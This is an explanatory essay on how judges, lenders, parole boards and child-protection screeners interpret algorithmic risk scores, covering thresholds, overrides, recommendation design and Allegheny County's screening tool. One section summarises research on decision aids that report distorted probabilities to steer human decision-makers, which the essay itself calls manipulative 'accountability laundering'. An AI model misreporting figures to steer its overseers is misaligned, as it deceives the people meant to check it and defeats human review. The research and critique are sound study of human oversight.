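# Forecast or recommendation: how judges, lenders and caseworkers read algorithmic risk scores, and what that means for human oversight

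## Risk scores and the different ways to read them

A risk score is a number or level that a statistical model assigns to a case to show how likely a specified outcome is. In the United States, judges see these scores when they set bail, parole boards when they consider releasing a prisoner, lenders when they consider an applicant, and child-protection staff when someone reports abuse or neglect. These decision-makers usually make the final decision, but they may read the same score as a forecast of what someone will do, a forecast of what another official will decide, or advice about what to do now.

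### Four settings

After an arrest, a judge decides the conditions on which the person may go home before trial. One common condition is money bail, which the person must post to leave jail. The judge often has only a few minutes to decide, and the decision can have lasting consequences. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky defendant who could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail awaiting trial. Many courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to score defendants. According to *How the PSA Works*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a project that helps courts adopt the tool, the PSA uses nine factors, including age, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. Points for these factors produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest, plus a flag if arrest for a violent offence looks more likely.

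A parole board decides whether a prisoner may leave before the sentence ends. In New York the board must take guidance from risk scores, and the state's courts have applied that rule to COMPAS, a commercial assessment. Louisiana gives its own score, TIGER, much more weight. ProPublica and Verite News reported that the corrections department and university researchers built TIGER to match prisoners with classes and counselling. From 2018 the parole board weighed it as one factor among many, but under a 2024 law a prisoner with a moderate or high rating cannot get a hearing.

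Consumer lenders have used scores for decades. FICO scores, the best known, run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means lower risk. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US bank regulator's examination manual whose text dates from 2007, says they rank consumers by their likelihood of serious delinquency over the next 24 months. VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?*, from the company behind a competing score, defines the event more exactly as falling 90 days or more behind on any obligation. Each lender picks its own cut-off, and FICO notes that no single minimum applies everywhere. Some banks have an employee review applications with middling scores.

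Researchers have studied Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, more closely than any other child-protection case. When a report of suspected neglect or abuse comes in, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator or close the matter. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each referral a score from 1 to 20. The investigator who later visits the family never sees the score. *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024), a paper from the county's Department of Human Services, describes the score as an estimate of the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. But the department's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". These are different events, because a child can be harmed without the case reaching a judge.

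### Forecasts, recommendations and what surrounds them

A forecast is a statement of how likely an outcome is, and it leaves open what anyone should do. A recommendation is a statement of what the decision-maker should do, and it may be based on a forecast. The decision is the act that settles the case, for example when a judge sets bail or a bank refuses a loan. The target outcome is the recorded event that the developers trained the model to predict, such as a rearrest, a loan default or a removal order.

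The FDIC points out that most scores only rank people by risk, so a raw score is often not yet a forecast in this sense. Before a given score can stand for, say, one bad account in 20, the bank has to compare scores with what borrowers actually did and adjust the scale, which statisticians call calibration. Similarly, a judge who hears that a defendant's risk level is "moderate" knows that the defendant ranks above "low" but may have no idea what percentage either word stands for.

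The threshold is the probability at which the advised or chosen action changes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, argue that data cannot settle whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance of reoffending should count as high risk, because the choice is normative. The label "high risk" therefore combines a measurement with someone's view of how much risk is too much. Kentucky's bail tool of 2011 to 2013 had a 24-point scale, on which 13 counted as moderate risk and 14 as high. Judges were told the level but never the points, so they could not tell when a moderate-risk and a high-risk defendant were only one point apart.

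In lending, a default is a failure to repay, but the word also means the action that follows unless the decision-maker changes it. Allegheny County's software uses defaults of this second kind. If a referral scores 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the program fills in the decision to investigate, and a supervisor who disagrees has to change it. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) stresses that an earlier version of this flag did not require an investigation. Staff followed it in 61% of flagged referrals between December 2016 and November 2018.

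The other 39% were overrides, meaning decisions that depart from the recommendation or from the action people think a score implies. An override can take very little effort. In Kentucky, a judge only had to give a reason over the phone, and "flight risk" was enough. The county presents overrides as proof that people remain in charge, whereas the FDIC warns banks that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off.

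Deference means moving one's decision towards the model's output because the model gave it, whether or not the output is right. Some deference is sensible if the model is good. Automation bias is excessive deference, as when people follow wrong outputs or miss what the system did not flag. Writers do not always distinguish the two. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) applies "automation bias" to any tendency to believe computers or follow their advice. It gives two plausible causes. Officials may lack the time, context or skill to judge the case themselves, or they may want to shed some responsibility by following the computer's advice.

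### One applicant, three readings

Suppose a bank's model estimates that an applicant for a personal loan has a 20% chance of defaulting. One employee takes this to mean that one in five such borrowers default. A colleague who has seen many applications go to the bank's credit committee takes it to mean that the committee will probably refuse the loan. Someone newer to the job reads it as an instruction to refuse the loan.

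"One in five such borrowers default" is a claim about a group, and a bank can test it by lending to them and counting the defaults. Of 200 borrowers with this forecast, about 40 should default. If the borrowers default independently of one another, the count should fall between roughly 29 and 51 about 95% of the time, so 80 defaults would show the forecast to be wrong. A single borrower who repays doesn't refute the forecast, since four in five should repay anyway. The FDIC gives a similar example, in which a credit bureau's chart shows one bad account in 20 at some score but the bank finds five in 20, so the scale most likely needs adjusting. A bank learns about repayment only from people it lends to, so if it refuses everyone with a 20% forecast, it never finds out whether the forecast was right.

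"The credit committee will probably refuse" is also a claim about events, but it has to be checked against the committee's records. If the committee approved most of the last fifty applicants with this forecast, the employee has misjudged the committee, whether or not those borrowers repaid. The 20% does not measure the chance of refusal either. A committee that refuses everyone above 15% would certainly refuse this applicant, while one with a cutoff of 25% would approve the application. The employee has added a belief about colleagues that did not come from the model. This reading is less strange than it may seem, because some tools do predict an official's decision, as with the removal orders in Allegheny County.

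A recommendation such as "refuse this loan" is harder to prove wrong than a forecast. The advice may have been sound even if the bank lends anyway and the borrower repays in full. Default rates still matter, and if only one in fifty such borrowers defaulted, the case for refusing would probably fail. But even a perfectly accurate forecast would not by itself make the advice right. Someone also has to weigh what the bank would lose from a default against what it would earn from a repaid loan, and perhaps how much a refusal would harm the applicant. A bank that charges high interest might lend at a 20% risk of default where a bank with thin margins would refuse, and neither would necessarily be wrong.

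In bail, APPR is a rare example of an organisation that tries to separate forecast from advice in its documents. Its *Promoting Success* states that the PSA makes no recommendation about whether to release or detain anyone. The advice comes from a separate document, the Release Conditions Matrix, a grid that matches pairs of scores to levels of supervision. Under APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, local judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and others write the grid together. In the places where researchers developed the PSA, people with the lowest scores succeeded about 90% of the time, but a county adopting the tool has to fill in the grid before it knows its own rates.

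Scores and recommendations are less clearly separated by the time they reach a courtroom. The *PSA Scoring App* calculates the scores and applies the local grid in a single program, and Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* refers to "release recommendations" that go with the scores. A judge who receives both together could easily mistake a local committee's advice for the model's.

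### Four arrangements, and why "the algorithm" is too vague

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright (2025) sorts decision systems into four types by how much of the work an algorithm does. The settings above include an example of each.

| Arrangement | What the decision-maker receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | The case information alone | Allegheny County call screeners before August 2016 |
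| Forecast only | A score or risk level | Kentucky bail judges before June 2011 |
| Forecast plus recommendation | A score or risk level, and an advised action | Kentucky bail judges after June 2011, for low- and moderate-risk defendants |
| A rule that decides | Nothing to decide | Louisiana prisoners with moderate or high ratings under the 2024 law |

An office can fit more than one row. In Allegheny County today, for a referral that scores 15, the screener sees a number with no action attached. For a referral that scores 19, with a ten-year-old in the home, the same screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" and no number, and the decision to investigate is already filled in. The screener therefore gets a forecast on one call and a recommendation on the next, and the forecast is vaguest when the advice is strongest.

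Research on these systems often doesn't distinguish between the two middle arrangements, a forecast alone and a forecast with a recommendation. Some studies compare judges' past decisions, made without an algorithm, with those a model would have made by itself. Others look at what happened after a court or agency adopted a tool. Some of these tools gave only a forecast and others added a recommendation, but the studies report the effect of "the algorithm" in either case.

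Suppose a county introduces the PSA and its matrix at the same time, and judges release more people over the next year. The judges may have learned that defendants were less risky than they had thought. Or they may have learned nothing, but found leniency less dangerous for themselves because they could point to an official recommendation. As McKay explains, a judge's mistakes are visible only when the judge is lenient, because a released defendant who commits a crime makes the news, while nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have committed one. The release figures would look the same in both cases, but to change them further, the county would need a better model in the first case and only a redrawn matrix in the second.

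Albright could separate the effect of recommendations from that of risk levels because Kentucky added recommendations to risk levels that judges could already see. The recommendations themselves changed bail decisions. Few places have introduced the two in such a clear sequence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish how well a tool predicts from how judges respond to it, but they describe the second question as what happens when a prediction enters the judge's decision "as a recommendation". Their conclusion that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions therefore combines the effects of forecasts and recommendations. This could hide strong effects among judges who received advice if those who received only a score barely responded.

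### What a reviewer can check

How reviewers read a score matters for human oversight because they can check only the kind of claim they read into it. A reviewer who sees a forecast of conduct will ask whether this person differs from others with the same score. One who sees a forecast of another official's decision will ask what that official tends to do. One who sees an instruction is likely to look for a good enough reason to disobey it, which leaves the reviewer more open to criticism. New York's parole rule requires such a reason only when the board denies release despite a favorable score. As New York courts describe the rule, the board must then name the scale it is departing from and give a reason specific to the prisoner.

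A 2021 parole hearing in Louisiana, reported by ProPublica, shows how easily people can confuse these questions. Alonzo Allen, who was serving 40 years on drug and gun charges, had a moderate risk rating. A board member asked him, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" and asked whether he thought he could prove it wrong. Allen said yes, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was driving a truck and had broken none of his parole conditions.

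This is almost no evidence of whether the forecast was accurate. If 40 in 100 people with a given rating reoffend, then 60 do not, and Allen can be one of the 60 even if the rating is perfectly accurate. But the board had evidence that the score left out, chiefly a warden's account of years of work on addiction and classes taken for no credit. This gave the board a reason to think that Allen was unlike the average man with his rating. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old with the same rating and a similar record, was due to make his case in September 2024, but two months before the hearing he learned by letter that he was no longer eligible.

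## How a probability becomes a recommendation

A statistical model produces Louisiana's parole ratings, but legislators decided which ratings rule out a hearing. Before any forecast can become a recommendation, someone has to decide what action should follow from it.

### The threshold

Suppose a judge has two options, to release a defendant or to detain him until trial. If the judge releases him, he may cause harm, which here means committing a crime or missing court. If the judge detains him, he may be someone who would have caused no harm. Let c_I be the cost of a needless detention, c_II the cost of a harmful release and p the probability of harm. Releasing him then has an expected cost of p × c_II, and detaining him has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I. Release is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

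p ≤ p* = c_I / (c_I + c_II)

The threshold p* depends only on how bad a harmful release is relative to a needless detention. If a harmful release is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%.

A defendant with a forecast of 30% falls between these thresholds, so the recommendation depends on how harmful each error is. If a mistaken release is four times as harmful as a needless detention, releasing him has an expected harm of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and detaining him 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the judge should detain him. If the two errors are equally harmful, the expected harms are 0.3 for release and 0.7 for detention, so the judge should release him.

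We can also use the formula in reverse, to work out the value judgement behind a cut-off. A county that recommends detention above 10% treats one harmful release as being as bad as nine needless detentions. If Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 20%, 35% and 45% were used as detention thresholds, one harmful release would count as much as 4, a little under 2 and about 1.2 needless detentions, respectively.

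This simplified picture of bail assigns no loss to detaining a defendant who would have caused harm, although he may still lose his job and the county still pays for the jail. Assigning a loss of 1 to every detention would raise the threshold from 20% to 25%. A missed court date is much less serious than a violent crime and should have a higher threshold, so no single cut-off suits a score that combines the two. Judges can also impose conditions such as supervision, and each of these would need its own threshold.

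### When going against the advice costs extra

A judge could treat a recommendation purely as information. "Detain" would then mean that the tool's estimate was above the cut-off, and the judge would combine this with whatever came out in court. A judge who understands the recommendation correctly and uses it this way cannot do worse on average than without it.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who also has something to lose by going against the advice. A designer chooses a rule that turns the tool's data into one of two recommendations. The judge sees the recommendation, adds private information and decides. The designer and the judge want to avoid the same two mistakes, but the judge faces an extra penalty for a mistake made by going against the recommendation. This penalty represents the extra blame, scrutiny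 or effort that a decision-maker expects from going against advice.

Let Δ_II be the extra cost of a harmful release when the advice was "detain", and Δ_I the extra cost of a needless detention when the advice was "release". The judge then has two thresholds instead of one:

- after "detain": c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)
- after "release": (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)

Suppose the basic losses are 1 and 4, and going against advice adds 5 to the judge's loss from a harmful release and 1 to the loss from a needless detention.

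| Recommendation | Judge's cost of a harmful release | Judge's cost of a needless detention | Threshold for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 1/5 = 20% |
| "Detain" | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 | 1/10 = 10% |
| "Release" | 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2/6 = 33% |

Suppose a judge puts a defendant's risk at 15%, and would do so with or without the tool because it adds nothing to what she knows. Perhaps the tool counted three missed court dates, and she has learned that he was in hospital for two of them. Without a recommendation, she releases him because 15% is below her threshold of 20%. With a "detain" recommendation in the file, her threshold is 10%, so she detains him.

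Releasing 100 defendants like him would lead to 15 harmful releases, which are as bad as 60 needless detentions if each harmful release counts four times as much. Detaining all 100 would lead to 85 needless detentions. Likewise, a judge who puts the risk at 25% would detain without advice but releases when the advice is "release", which is also the worse choice under the original weighting. In both cases the judge's private information is lost. Someone who reads the file later cannot tell whether a judge who followed "detain" thought the risk was 15% or 60%.

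McLaughlin and Spiess prove that when judges stand to lose more by deviating from a given recommendation, they follow it at least as often as before, and outcomes stay the same or get worse. If judges stand to lose an extreme amount, they deviate only when they are practically certain. In some settings any recommendation is worse than none, such as when judges stand to lose a great deal by deviating and the tool's information is much poorer than theirs.

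The damage isn't necessarily large. In one of the paper's examples, the judge and the tool each see a random number between 0 and 1, and harm occurs when the two add up to 1 or more. With losses of 1 and 4 for the two kinds of error, a judge working alone has an average loss of 0.40 per defendant. If the tool recommends detention whenever its number is above one half, and the judge treats this purely as information, the average falls to 0.20. The extra loss of 5 for going against "detain" raises it to only about 0.21, and even an unlimited extra loss would not raise it above 0.225. Despite the distortion, the advice helps here because the tool has a lot of information that the judge lacks.

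The example also shows that the best advice can differ from the best decision. A tool that decided by itself should detain everyone whose number is above 0.2. When the tool only advises, a cut-off of one half works better, because the judge already weighs the harm from each kind of mistake and an even split gives her the most information. If going against "detain" carries an extra penalty, the cut-off should be higher still, so that the tool recommends detention less often.

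### A bare score can work like advice

McLaughlin and Spiess argue that dropping the recommendation and showing only the score may not solve the problem, because the judge can work out what the score implies. If everyone in the courthouse knows that the threshold for detention is 20%, a score of 30% amounts to a recommendation to detain. A judge who releases that defendant and turns out to be wrong will have to explain why they released someone with a recorded score of 30%.

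In one version of the model, the extra cost grows with the score. Suppose the extra cost of a harmful release rises in proportion to the score, reaching 5 at a score of 100%, and a needless detention carries no extra cost. A score of 30% then adds 1.5, which lowers the judge's threshold from 20% to about 15%. A score of 80% adds 4 and lowers it to about 11%. A higher score therefore raises the judge's estimate of the risk and also reduces how much risk she will accept.

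When a court gives judges both a score and a recommendation that follows mechanically from it, the model implies that the recommendation adds no information about the defendant. If the judge and the county weigh the possible harms in the same way, the recommendation can only distort the decision. A county might still have a good reason to add one if it thinks its judges are weighing those harms wrongly.

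That possibility matters because the model starts from the assumption that judges and designers agree. Suppose a judge gives a harmful release 9 times the weight of a needless detention because she fears bad headlines, while the county gives it 4 times the weight. Her threshold for detention is 10%, and the county's is 20%. If detaining someone despite a "release" recommendation added 1.25 to the weight she gives a needless detention, her threshold would rise to 2.25/11.25, or 20%, matching the county's. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that the pressure to follow advice can improve decisions in such cases, even though some private information is still lost. The pressure can therefore be a distortion or a legitimate way to apply a policy, depending on whose weights should count.

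### Withholding output in uncertain cases

If recommendations distort decisions, a tool could withhold some of them, ideally in cases near the threshold. If an unnecessary detention counts as a loss of 1 and a mistaken release as a loss of 4, then at a risk of exactly 20% both options have an expected loss of 0.8, and the tool's estimate gives no reason to prefer either. What the judge learned in court should then decide the case, and a recommendation either way could outweigh it.

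The tool might recommend release, recommend detention or make no recommendation. Having three outputs helps even a judge who feels no pressure, because they carry more information than two. It helps more if the judge is under pressure, provided that nobody blames her for either choice when the tool makes no recommendation. Under that condition, McLaughlin and Spiess prove that some three-output rule does at least as well as both the judge alone and the tool alone.

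Withholding a numerical score is harder to justify, because it takes information away. A judge who felt no penalty for deviating from the recommendation would generally make worse decisions without the score. For a judge who does feel one, hiding a narrow band of scores around the threshold can still improve her decisions on balance. This argument depends on the model's assumption that she treats a missing score as the average risk within the hidden band. If judges came to believe that a missing score meant high risk, its absence would work as a recommendation too.

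*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) does not assume any particular motive for following advice. The November 2026 version proves which rule is best in the worst case (the maximin standard) for a designer who knows how people decide unaided but not how they will respond to the tool. The proof assumes that advice never pushes people towards the opposite action, and that having the tool does not make them worse at the cases they decide for themselves. It also assumes that people follow advice at least sometimes, and at least as readily when their own decision would have been wrong as when it would have been right.

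Suppose a bail court treats releasing someone who causes harm as four times as bad as detaining someone who would not have. Under the rule, the designer takes past defendants who look alike in the tool's data and checks how judges decided their cases without it. If more than 20% of those released went on to cause harm, the tool recommends detention for similar defendants. If more than 80% of those detained would have caused no harm, it recommends release. If both conditions hold, it gives the recommendation with the larger expected gain. If neither holds, it gives none, because judges' mistakes are too rare for the opposite action to be better on average.

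A court would have trouble applying this, because it cannot see what the people it detained would have done if released. McLaughlin and Spiess list this among the obstacles and propose instead assigning several recommendation rules at random and keeping whichever recommendation worked best for each type of case. This works only if people respond to "detain" the same way whichever rule produced it. They may not, since they probably give less weight to a warning that appears on every second file than to a rare one.

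Fear of blame could also violate the assumption about who follows advice, since it may lead people to overturn good decisions as easily as bad ones. A version of the proof also covers this case and shows that the more designers suspect such behaviour, the more recommendations they may want to withhold.

McLaughlin and Spiess also ran an online experiment with 1,083 people, who each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, and the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. Using either piece of information perfectly would have made 76% of decisions correct. Unaided participants got 69.5% right. Those who received the algorithm's best prediction as a recommendation got 76.2% right, so people and algorithm together did no better than the algorithm could have done alone.

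Participants did better with advice that allowed for what they already knew. Every engineering applicant was good, and participants could see who had applied for engineering. One version therefore gave the best advice for the other applicants, so it recommended against a personality type that the plain version recommended hiring. Participants who used it got 81.6% right, although they overrode 26% of its recommendations, compared with 20% for the plain version. Participants got 78.8% right with a version of the plain advice that withheld uncertain recommendations, and 80.1% with one that combined both changes.

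The experiment is decent evidence that the best prediction need not be the best advice, but it is weaker evidence for withholding uncertain recommendations. Withholding them worked better than the plain version, but the version with the best result always gave a recommendation. Participants' bonuses depended only on whether their decisions were correct, so overriding a recommendation carried no penalty of its own. The experiment therefore did not test how people decide when an override could count against them.

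### Where the cost comes from, and when deference is sensible

McLaughlin and Spiess give two kinds of reason to expect decision-makers to be reluctant to go against a recommendation, one of which is institutional. A doctor facing a malpractice suit has to show that the treatment did not depart from accepted practice, which is harder if the software advised something else. A manager can explain a bad hire more easily if every test was favourable. In bail, only lenient mistakes come to light, so judges are probably more reluctant to go against "detain" than "release", and "detain" is likely to distort their decisions more.

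The other reason is psychological. Prospect theory, a standard account of how people deviate from rational choice, holds that people judge results against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. If the recommendation becomes the reference point and losses count twice as much as gains, the judge's thresholds become 11% after "detain" and 33% after "release", close to those in the table. It matters which explanation is right because a court could reduce institutional blame by changing how it reviews decisions, but a judge's own aversion to losses might remain after any such change.

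An override may also carry a flat cost, such as a form or a phone call required however the case turns out, as it did in Kentucky. A flat cost shifts the thresholds in the same direction, but if overriding "detain" costs more than 1, the cost of a needless detention, the judge will detain a defendant she knows to be harmless. In the main model she never does that, because she incurs the extra cost only if she turns out to be wrong. Small amounts of paperwork are unlikely to have this effect in bail, where the stakes are high, but they could easily have it in routine work where each mistake seems minor and the queue is long.

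Deference can still be rational. Suppose the judge would have put the risk at 15% by herself, but the tool puts it at 30%, using everything she has seen as well as thousands of past cases. She should move to about 30% and detain the defendant, whether or not anyone would blame her for releasing him. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if a decision-maker has no private information and always follows the advice, the best recommendation is whatever the algorithm would have decided alone. Overrides by someone with no private information would on average do no good.

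An observer can't tell whether a judge learned something from the tool or was afraid to contradict it. Albright's test of whether recommendations change judges' incentives avoids this problem by using judges who already had the risk levels.

An accurate score can mislead even a judge who has no fear of blame. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that people with private information who trust higher scores more can make worse decisions than they could have made, even when the score is perfectly calibrated. This can happen because calibration holds on average over everything the person might know. Suppose a score rises with missed court dates, and only the judge knows which defendants missed them because of serious illness. Among those defendants, a higher score might go with a lower risk, because the sickest miss the most dates and are the least able to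 commit crimes. The score could still be right on average across all defendants. The theorem shows that such situations exist, but not how common they are.

### Advice designed to steer

The models so far describe how a tool can help someone who mostly shares its designer's aims. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, ask how far a tool could control someone who doesn't. In one example, a loan manager underrates high probabilities. An applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, but if the tool reports 80%, the manager acts as if it were 67%. If the tool reports 94%, he acts as if it were 80%. In another example, a judge is more lenient towards women. The tool can get the same decision for a man and a woman who deserve the same treatment by reporting 0.64 for him and 0.27 for her, on a scale where higher is more favourable.

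Xu and Dean show that, under fairly general assumptions, the tool can learn these habits from past decisions made while its reports were still truthful, without experimenting on people. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes the related claim that an AI with inaccurate confidence can improve its users' calibration when it is teaching them to make decisions.

This steering stops working once the manager realises that 94% means 80%. He will correct for the exaggeration and, if he wants a different outcome from the designer, act on his own preference. The designer then has to make the tool exaggerate more, and the manager corrects more. Xu and Dean find that when each side anticipates the other, only coarse information gets through, such as the range in which the true figure lies. The further apart their aims are, the wider the ranges have to be. In the worst case, the tool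 gives everyone the same recommendation and the manager learns nothing.

The moral objection to this method is that it is manipulative. Xu and Dean raise the objection themselves and call it "accountability laundering". The judge appears to have the final say and takes the blame for mistakes, while the designer gets the decisions he wanted without answering for them. The method also gives up the main advantage of a forecast, that people can check it. If the tool reports a 94% chance of repayment for a group of borrowers and only 80% of them repay, a bank that compares the reports with its records will conclude that the model is broken. The analysis also assumes that the judge knows nothing that the tool doesn't. A judge who departed from the score because of relevant information the tool lacked could look biased, and the tool might learn to cancel out the information that human review is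 supposed to add.

Adjusting advice to its audience isn't always deceptive, though. The cut-offs that McLaughlin and Spiess recommend also differ from what the tool would decide alone, but the judge in their model knows the rule. In the hiring experiment, participants could see which personality types led to which recommendation, and the adjusted advice still helped them most. A county could publish a rule like that, but disclosing the adjustment behind the loan manager's 94% would undo the correction, which works only as long as he believes the number.

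## What the score predicts: a person's conduct or another official's decision

The threshold formula depends on p, the probability that a released defendant will cause harm. Courts and agencies don't record harm itself, so developers train their models on recorded events, such as arrests or removal orders. Someone other than the person scored usually has to act before such an event is recorded, in which case the score partly predicts what that other person will do.

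### Who has to act before an outcome counts

Criminal risk tools predict rearrest, failure to appear in court or a new conviction, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Suppose two men shoplift equally often, but one lives where police patrol every day and the other where they rarely do. Police are more likely to arrest the first man, so an accurate model of rearrest should give him the higher score. A judge who reads that score as a forecast of theft will wrongly think the first man steals more.

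Target outcomes differ in how much they depend on other people:

| Target outcome | What the person scored may have done | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | Stayed away | Court staff, who record the absence |
| Rearrest | Committed a crime, or nothing | Police |
| New conviction | Committed a crime | Police, a prosecutor, and a judge or jury |
| Return to prison from parole | Committed a crime or broke a parole condition | A parole officer, then usually the board |
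| Foster-care placement | Harmed or neglected a child | Someone who reports it, county staff and a judge |
| Loan default | Stopped paying | The lender, to a small extent |
| Loan approval | Applied | The lender |

More than most outcomes, return to prison depends on both the parolee's conduct and the parole officer's decisions. One officer may report every failed drug test while another gives warnings, so a model trained on their records will reflect the behavior of both parolees and officers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi complain that studies of how well these tools predict often pay too little attention to how the recorded outcomes come about. A tool can score well in such a study by accurately predicting what police or parole officers will do.

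A prison planner estimating how many beds the state will need next year should use a forecast of returns to prison that reflects officers' habits. A parole board trying to prevent crime needs a forecast of crime, but it may have only the planner's forecast.

Loan default depends more on a person's own conduct than rearrest does, because someone who has committed no crime can still be rearrested, while a borrower who pays every instalment on time will not be recorded as a default. Lenders still have some influence, since a bank can give a struggling customer more time and decides when to write off a loan as a loss.

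This advantage disappears if the developer trains the model on past approvals instead of past repayments. Suppose a bank has refused nearly everyone in their first year of self-employment. A model trained on its approvals will give such an applicant perhaps a 5% chance of approval, which accurately predicts the bank's decision. The score contains no information about whether these applicants would repay, because the bank has lent to hardly any of them. A new employee who sees "5%" on the screen could easily mistake it for a judgement of the applicant's finances.

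### The two forecasts in Allegheny County's first tool

Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2017), who developed the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, explain in *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* that call screeners would ideally know a child's "latent" risk, the chance of future harm if nobody does anything. To model that risk, researchers would need a large group of children whom the county had left alone after a report. No such group exists, because screeners had sent about half of the reports for investigation, and what happened to those children depended partly on what the county did.

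More direct measures of harm failed for practical reasons. Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment were too rare to model, with only 21 children in about five years who had been the subject of a call more than 50 days earlier. Official findings of abuse or neglect meant little for the kind of report on which screeners have discretion. The developers settled on two other events and tied each to a different screening choice:

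- if the county screens the report out, the probability that someone will report the child again within two years
- if the county investigates, the probability that the child will enter foster care within two years

The re-referral model was meant to identify families the county could safely leave alone, and the placement model to find the children most likely to need an investigation. Both forecasts are coherent, but the screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. In the county's own example, the older of two children scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scores 7 and 11. The screener sees 15, which here is a forecast of what will happen if nobody investigates, but for another family the same score could be a forecast of what will happen if somebody does.

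According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), the first version flagged families for investigation based on the placement score alone. Two families could therefore both show a 20 while only one was flagged. A screener could reasonably have found this arbitrary, since they could not tell from the number which forecast it came from.

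The county dropped the re-referral forecast when it introduced a second version of the tool in late 2018. Allegheny County DHS's 2019 methodology report explained that high re-referral scores could reflect custody disputes and other situations in which people call repeatedly about the same thing. Initial reports were also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that forecast further reports tended to overrepresent Black children. Screeners also found that families with high re-referral scores often did not seem to need an investigation.

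### What a score of 20 means

The second version forecasts only court-ordered removal within two years. Each score covers 5% of the records used, where a record is one child in one report. A score of 20 means the child's predicted probability of removal is in the top 5%, but that probability could be 30% or 70%.

Research on the first version found that screeners had been dropping about a quarter of the reports that the model put in its highest-risk group. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports that when the county investigated reports in this group, about half of the children went into foster care. Among the lowest-risk reports that screeners sent for investigation, the rate was 1%. The ranking therefore separates families quite sharply, though about half of the children in the highest-risk group stayed out of foster care.

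A report takes the highest score of any child in it, so large families are more likely to get a high score. The top three of the 20 score bands hold 15% of the children's records. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one child in a report naming three scored 18 or more would be 39% (1 − 0.85³). The real figure is lower because siblings share most of their risk factors, but the effect still appears in the county's numbers. In 2019, 24% of all reports met the conditions for the high-risk protocol. Supervisors who overrode the protocol had to give a written reason.

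The county later added a second default, which was to close low-risk reports without an investigation. According to the 2019 report, a case counted as low-risk if its score was below 11 and no child was under 12, and 4% of reports qualified. By 2024, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, a report could qualify with a score of up to 12 if every child was at least seven.

### From "removal" to "harm"

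The county's descriptions of the forecast become less precise the further they are from the technical documents. The appendix to the 2019 methodology report says that the model predicts placement outside the home within two years of a report that the county investigated. The main text of the same report instead refers to safety issues so serious that they lead to a court-ordered placement, which suggests that the model detects the danger and the court merely confirms it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a web page for a general audience, describes the likelihood that a child "will later experience a foster care placement" and omits the condition that somebody investigates. The department's main page for the tool uses the word "harm", which omits the judge's decision as well.

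This matters for the screener's decision. "This child is likely to come to harm" suggests that the county should step in to prevent it. "If we investigate, a judge will probably remove this child" describes what may follow from stepping in. The second statement may still be a good reason to investigate, if judges remove children only from real danger. But a screener who has read only the main page doesn't know that the case for investigating depends on how judges decide.

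In its 2018 FAQ, the county responds to the charge that its tool just predicts what the child-welfare system will do. It argues that placement is "reasonably independent" of the county because a judge decides on it and lawyers represent the parents, the child and the county. This is a fair point against the simplest version of the charge, that the tool predicts the decisions of the caseworkers who use it. It is less convincing about which cases reach the judge. A court can refuse a removal that the county wants, but it will rarely consider a family that the county's staff never investigated or decided not to pursue. Re-referral was more independent of the county, since the calls come from neighbours, teachers and others, but it turned out to be a worse measure of danger than placement.

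A better test compares the scores with something that neither the county nor the court decides. The developers linked the records to those of the hospital that most of the county's children use. In the first version, 0.65% of children with the highest placement score had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with the lowest. For the second version, they compared the odds of a later visit (the chance of a visit divided by the chance of no visit) between children in high-risk reports and all the others. They included cancer as a check, because a score that identifies abuse should be unrelated to cancer.

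| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

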